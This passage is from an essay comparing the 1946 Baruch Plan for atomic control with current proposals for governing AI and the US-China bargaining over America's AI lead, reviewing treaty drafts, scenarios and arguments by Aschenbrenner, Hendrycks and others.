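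Gromyko's plan would instead have left the Americans exposed, because they would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some in secret. The United States would have kept its expertise and could have built more bombs, so its loss would have been easier to reverse than the loss of Soviet secrecy. Even so, no American government would have accepted the plan, and historians think the Soviets knew this. The Soviets seem to have proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American program.

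Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be a threat of war, which other countries could make with or without a vote. The Soviets had more reason to worry about who would run the agency than about the veto. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, expected any international body to be "in reality, probably… American."

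The Commission approved the American plan on December 30, 1946, by a vote of 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because international control could not work without the Soviets. The lopsided vote did serve one of Baruch's aims, which was to make sure Moscow got the blame.

### An offer to give up the monopoly, or a way to keep it

Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed their plan could work. Even Baruch's version would have ended with the United States handing over its bombs, and no country had offered to give up its best weapon before.

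The main evidence that the plan was a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly is how Baruch and Truman handled it. Baruch's team supported international control only if the United States did not have to make substantial compromises, and dropped the idea when the Soviets rejected their terms. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement."

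The staging alone does not prove bad faith, because a cautious government that sincerely meant to disarm would also want to know what its rival had before destroying its own weapons. But a sincere government would have looked for ways to share the risk, such as halting bomb production when the survey began. Stimson had suggested stopping production as an opening offer in September 1945. Baruch's refusal to bargain over such measures makes bad faith a more convincing explanation for his plan, though not for the report it was based on.

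A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin was already committed to his own bomb and does not seem to have feared an arms race. He was hostile to foreign inspectors of any kind, and by "scientific exchange" he meant getting information out of the Americans. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Summerscales says the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before they rejected Baruch's version, but that interest did not commit them to anything.

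Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had several causes, each probably sufficient on its own. One was Stalin's attitude. Another was that many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe and for leverage, and did not fear an arms race because they were sure of staying ahead. The two governments were also in conflict over Europe and Iran. Stalin would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his survival. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries were equally strong.

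As an attempt to use the American atomic monopoly as leverage, the Baruch Plan won nothing from the Soviets. But the plan failed for many reasons, so its failure is weak evidence about any one of them. It cannot show that unfair staging prevented an agreement, or that fair staging would have produced one.

### What AI researchers take from the Baruch Plan

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, argued in 2025 that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The lesson they drew for AI is that rivals will not see rules as fair if those rules lock in one country's technological lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes their argument in a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI.

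Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think the treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers have similar ideas of what stability would mean.

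The treaty also suggests a limit to their lesson. Most countries without nuclear weapons signed it even though it locked in the position of the five that already had them. They had little prospect of catching up, and many wanted help with nuclear power or assurance that their neighbors would not get nuclear weapons. The lesson therefore applies best to a rival that thinks it can catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and as China may now. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) likewise predict that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place.

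Hatz defends the analogy against critics who think AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. She argues that researchers mostly use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn what won't work and make ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That seems right, although her method favors this conclusion because she left out works that discussed the analogy without drawing recommendations from it, and thorough skeptics would have drawn few.

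Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons are worth little to a country that can already survive an attack and strike back. A country with a few hundred well-protected missiles can live with being second. Nobody knows of a similar point in AI beyond which a further lead matters little, so a rival may find permanent second place much more frightening, which directly affects how an AI lead would work as leverage.

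### Two plans for controlling AI

Two recent proposals differ in how they treat the country that leads in AI. Both aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because their authors think it could cause human extinction. In both, the United States is ahead and has to reach an agreement with China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban any new AI model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that many. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between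 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller ones freely. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing models.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would then gather the chips in monitored facilities. China would have to reveal how many chips it has and where they are, much like the survey of Soviet uranium, but the United States would have to do the same. A council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the agreement, so neither could be outvoted as the Soviets were in 1946. The full treaty would come into force gradually.

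One of the drawbacks the draft lists is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI," which may overstate the loss. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. Under a joint freeze, that company could not use those months to train a better model, and American companies would keep the better models they already had. The United States would give up the chance to make its lead much larger, but if the treaty collapsed, it could resume training while still ahead. The Chinese government could therefore see a freeze as locking in the American lead, though that lead would matter less if nobody could build on it.

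*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the leader give up much more. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish nearly all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, who wrote it, call this "Plan A" and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal lets the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

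In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing power, and the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the group calls total research transparency. Companies publish their algorithms, and anyone can study the records of their experiments. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to copy a model, stay secret. The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates very roughly that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to covert projects under this system, compared with about 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centers. The group accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and thinks outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

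China would have to open its data centers to American auditors. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their notes on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. No body like the Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the technology.

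The United States could leave Plan A without losing much until the companies publish their algorithms. It would have lost some time and shown China where its chips were, but it would have learned where China's were and kept its research secret. After publication, it could not regain its lead in algorithms. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, the weaker side had to make the irreversible disclosure, and had to make it first.

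| Proposal | What the leader gives up first | What the rival must reveal | If the deal collapses partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nothing comparable | Its uranium, at the start | The leader keeps its bombs and knows the rival's secrets |
| Gromyko's plan | All its bombs, within three months | Little until the bombs are gone | The leader keeps its expertise but has no bombs |
| Scher and colleagues | Larger training runs | Its chips, as the leader must too | The leader keeps its better models |
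| AI Futures Project | New training runs, then its algorithms | Its chips, then its research | The leader keeps its lead only if the collapse comes before publication |

Like Acheson's consultants, Kokotajlo and colleagues planned for the possibility that their deal would collapse. In their scenario, China puts its new data centers in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each government is expected to destroy its own computers before its rival can seize them. The 1946 consultants wanted every side to have some atomic plants if their plan broke down, while Plan A would leave both sides with far fewer chips. That outcome depends on both governments destroying very valuable equipment in a crisis, when each might hope to keep its own and capture the other's.

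Both AI proposals also depend on chips staying scarce. In 1946 experts thought good uranium was rare enough for one agency to own, but by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for that to work. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, but Alexander warns that better chips and algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's computers. Inspectors could not realistically find every machine of that size.

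### Whether the leader would accept

Plan A follows the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues drew, since it would give China what Alexander calls an enforced tie in a race it was losing. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the features that would attract China are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment." A reply defending the plan, in the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, concedes part of this. The side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, it would want one less and the United States might want one more.

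A shared fear of disaster could make a deal possible. In the earlier example of two states dividing 100 units a year, a leader with a four-year lead averages 58 without a deal, so it would turn down an even split. Suppose the leader thinks racing has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Its average falls to about 52, so it would still refuse. At 14 percent, its average falls just below 50, and it would do better to accept. A leader that expects to stay ahead for all ten years, and so averages 70, would have to put the risk at about 29 percent before an even split became the better choice. These thresholds would be lower if the leader regarded extinction as worse than getting nothing.

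Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, but the estimate that matters is the leading government's own. Most American officials in 1946 expected to win an arms race and saw little reason to give up much to avoid one. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government acts wisely, while China behaves as it would in real life. It predicts opposition to the plan from the leading AI companies and much of the executive branch. The scenario therefore tests whether a rival would accept a tie much more than whether a leader would offer one.

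## The American AI lead in bargaining with China

In 2026 the American government wanted to keep its AI lead, and it did not offer China parity. The lead was the margin, in time or capability, by which the most advanced American AI was ahead of China's. On May 14, during President Donald Trump's summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance." He said the lead was also why Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards for AI, and according to David Lawder's Reuters report on the interview, he did not think there would be any such talks if China were ahead.

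Bessent also hoped the United States would write the rules for AI. He said it would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world." Events over the next six months support his explanation of why China came to the talks more than they support this hope.

### What the talks produced

In May the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. They had more reason to worry because Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software. But the two governments signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

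When Xi visited Washington in September, he urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported "no major breakthroughs." The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name. In its text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government still called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

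Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for human control of AI, but does not mention a military agreement. If there was one, it extended a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

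China appears to have given up little, if anything, here. Xi was already asking for safety cooperation, and a warning channel is a very small concession. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent may still be right that the American lead made China keener to talk. But China had already signed an international declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and held AI talks with American officials in Geneva in 2024, and by May 2026 both governments had Mythos to worry about. Agreeing to talk is also a much smaller concession than agreeing to terms. In 1945, Molotov came to London for talks but conceded nothing on Romania.

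Byrnes had wanted specific changes in the Balkans, but Trump asked China for little in 2026. China, which was behind in AI, asked for safeguards, and the United States hesitated. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because the American government demanded so few concessions, the talks are a weak test of whether an AI lead can win them.

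### Selling chips, making threats and setting rules

A government with an AI lead can try to use it by withholding or selling chips and models, letting a rival fear what its AI could do in a war or cyberattack, or setting rules before the rival catches up.

The United States has used chips more than any other part of its AI lead in bargaining with China. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but licenses the H200, a less powerful chip from the American company Nvidia. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. In November Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on the United States later, which limits what Washington can get by offering to sell.

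Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban by renting American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers must now identify the Chinese companies using them. The rule also requires more licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua linked the rule to any bargain over AI.

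If Washington lifts its chip ban in exchange for concessions, China gets the chips and the American lead shrinks. Stimson's idea of trading atomic information for political settlements had the same drawback. A government therefore has to decide whether to keep its lead or trade it away, and in November 2026 the Trump administration was mostly trying to keep it.

China has leverage of its own, particularly through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exporting them, shortly after the United States had extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Trump and Xi met that month, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. China had made the United States suspend the extension despite being behind in AI.

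China's influence may also have slowed enforcement of the chip ban. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

The United States probably has more leverage over countries that want its chips and cannot expect to make their own than over China. In *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described a "strategy of leverage" in which Washington would sell chips to such countries on conditions that serve American interests. This could indirectly limit China's access to chips, but Washington would be bargaining with third countries, and China would not have to agree to anything.

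There is no public record of the United States threatening China with AI. In November Bessent described the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. That is a defensive argument, but Chinese officials could reasonably worry about what American intelligence agencies would do with a model like Mythos. If they do worry, the lead may deter them from some actions even if no American official mentions it.

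Bessent's hope of setting the rules conflicts with Trump's position at Shenzhen, where he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The closest thing to Bessent's plan is an exchange of methods for testing models before release, which he said he expected from the new dialogue. Chinese developers might adopt American methods if those methods are better. But China has agreed only to exchange views, and American practice is a weak model for the world as long as Washington is unwilling to make much of it compulsory.

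### The case for bargaining from a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that a country a year or two ahead when this began could gain an overwhelming military advantage. It could also use part of its lead to make its AI safe, while a country only two months ahead would have too little time to do so.

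Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

This closely resembles the delayed showdown that Alperovitz attributed to Truman. AI strategists usually invoke the atomic monopoly itself without citing Alperovitz, so the connection to his thesis is an inference. Aschenbrenner's plan is more generous than anything Byrnes had in mind, because it gives the weaker side a reason besides fear to accept.

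Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a slower version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' supply and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then share AI's benefits with any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same offer. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

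In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still opposed selling China advanced chips, because he wanted to give democracies more time. He does not treat chips as something to trade with China. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

The main problem for both plans is that China could not enforce the leading country's promises later. Suppose the United States guarantees in 2028 that it will leave the Chinese government alone, and by 2030 has AI that could overthrow it. The guarantee would then depend entirely on American goodwill, but China would have had to accept the deal while it still had some power to resist. Aschenbrenner's timing makes this worse, because he would make the offer only after China had nearly lost.

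### The case against

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage its project rather than wait for such an offer. The rivals might start by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then go on to attack power plants or bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War nuclear standoff. They want the United States to stay competitive in AI, but think an open bid for dominance would provoke an attack.

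If they are right, an AI lead is most dangerous to the state that holds it just before it becomes decisive. Stalin had no comparable option in 1945, because the Americans already had the bomb when he had to decide how to respond, and he could not destroy their plants. Aschenbrenner did foresee sabotage and wanted much stronger security around American AI projects. He also intended his offer partly to keep China from making a last desperate attack. But to prevent an attack, the offer would have to come early, before China was sure it had lost, and at that point the United States might not feel sure enough of winning to make it.

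Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A state races because it thinks superintelligence will give the winner a decisive military advantage, but if that is true, its rival has a strong reason to go to war to stop it. AI that powerful would also be very hard to control, and whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman think each government would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and would race only because it did not trust the other.

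Some invented numbers show how much depends on that preference. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence that far. But suppose it values racing alone at 5, because it expects to win safely. It will then race however much it trusts its rival, and inspections won't help. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about which set of numbers better describes the American government.

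Aschenbrenner also doubts that restraint could last. Once AI can speed up AI research, a state that secretly broke an agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where a few extra warheads change little because both sides have thousands. His objection is strong if the agreement relies on trust, but weaker if each side can monitor the other's chips.

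*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state might reassure its rivals. A reassurance is convincing only if a state that was lying would lose something by offering it. Stimson's offer to stop making bombs would have met this standard, because a government planning to threaten Moscow would have wanted more bombs. A warning channel does not meet it, because a government planning to dominate its rival could set one up just as easily. A limit on the computing power used for training would be more convincing if Chinese inspectors could check it.

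### How an AI lead differs from the atomic monopoly

The American AI lead is much narrower than the atomic monopoly was. The monopoly lasted four years, while Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Their estimate is a year old, so the gap may have changed. It also covers only models, and Bessent thinks China is much further behind in chips.

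An American lead of six months would be about as long as the time between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits. China could draw out the talks for that long and end up with roughly the AI capabilities the United States had when they began. Washington would gain little by threatening to withhold a model when a Chinese one almost as good was about to appear.

But China could take longer than six months to close a six-month lag, since American companies keep improving their models too. How much the lag matters depends on the speed of progress. A rival six months behind would have about 71 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubled every year, but less than 2 percent if it doubled every month. Aschenbrenner's argument requires something like the faster rate. The earlier example of a closing lead assumed that the rival would reach parity on a known date, but an AI race may have no such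 date.

Another difference is that Truman's government owned its bombs and could decide alone whether to build, share or give them up, whereas private companies own the leading American models and sell access to them in most of the world. Trump can restrict the companies' exports, but he cannot easily offer China a benefit that they already sell, and without new laws he cannot easily promise that they will hold back. Nvidia also profits from selling the chips that Washington would like to ration. But private ownership might make a threat less alarming to China, because the American government does not automatically control what its companies build.

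The Trinity test gave Truman a date to wait for and proof that the bomb worked, and Hiroshima then proved it to everyone else. AI has no comparable test. Developers publish benchmark scores, but no score marks the point at which one state could disarm another. An American president who followed Aschenbrenner's plan would not know when the United States had clearly won, and the Chinese government might not believe that it had. China might also overestimate the American lead and attack a project that was nowhere near a decisive advantage. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this difficulty against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose theory depends on rivals seeing each other's progress fairly accurately.

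Finally, the bomb was a single weapon, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. It has thousands of uses, most of them civilian, and no equivalent of enriched uranium that a government could restrict. A country can benefit greatly from models that are a few months old, and may gain more by using them well than another country gains by using the newest model badly. On this view, the American lead gives Washington a modest commercial advantage in many areas but no moment of overwhelming power.

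That is a fair description of AI in late 2026, but Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Katzke all write about superintelligence, which they think would quickly give its owner a military advantage. If they are right, AI will become much more like the bomb, and a narrow lead could suddenly matter a great deal. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, China can live with being slightly behind and has little reason to make large concessions or risk a war.
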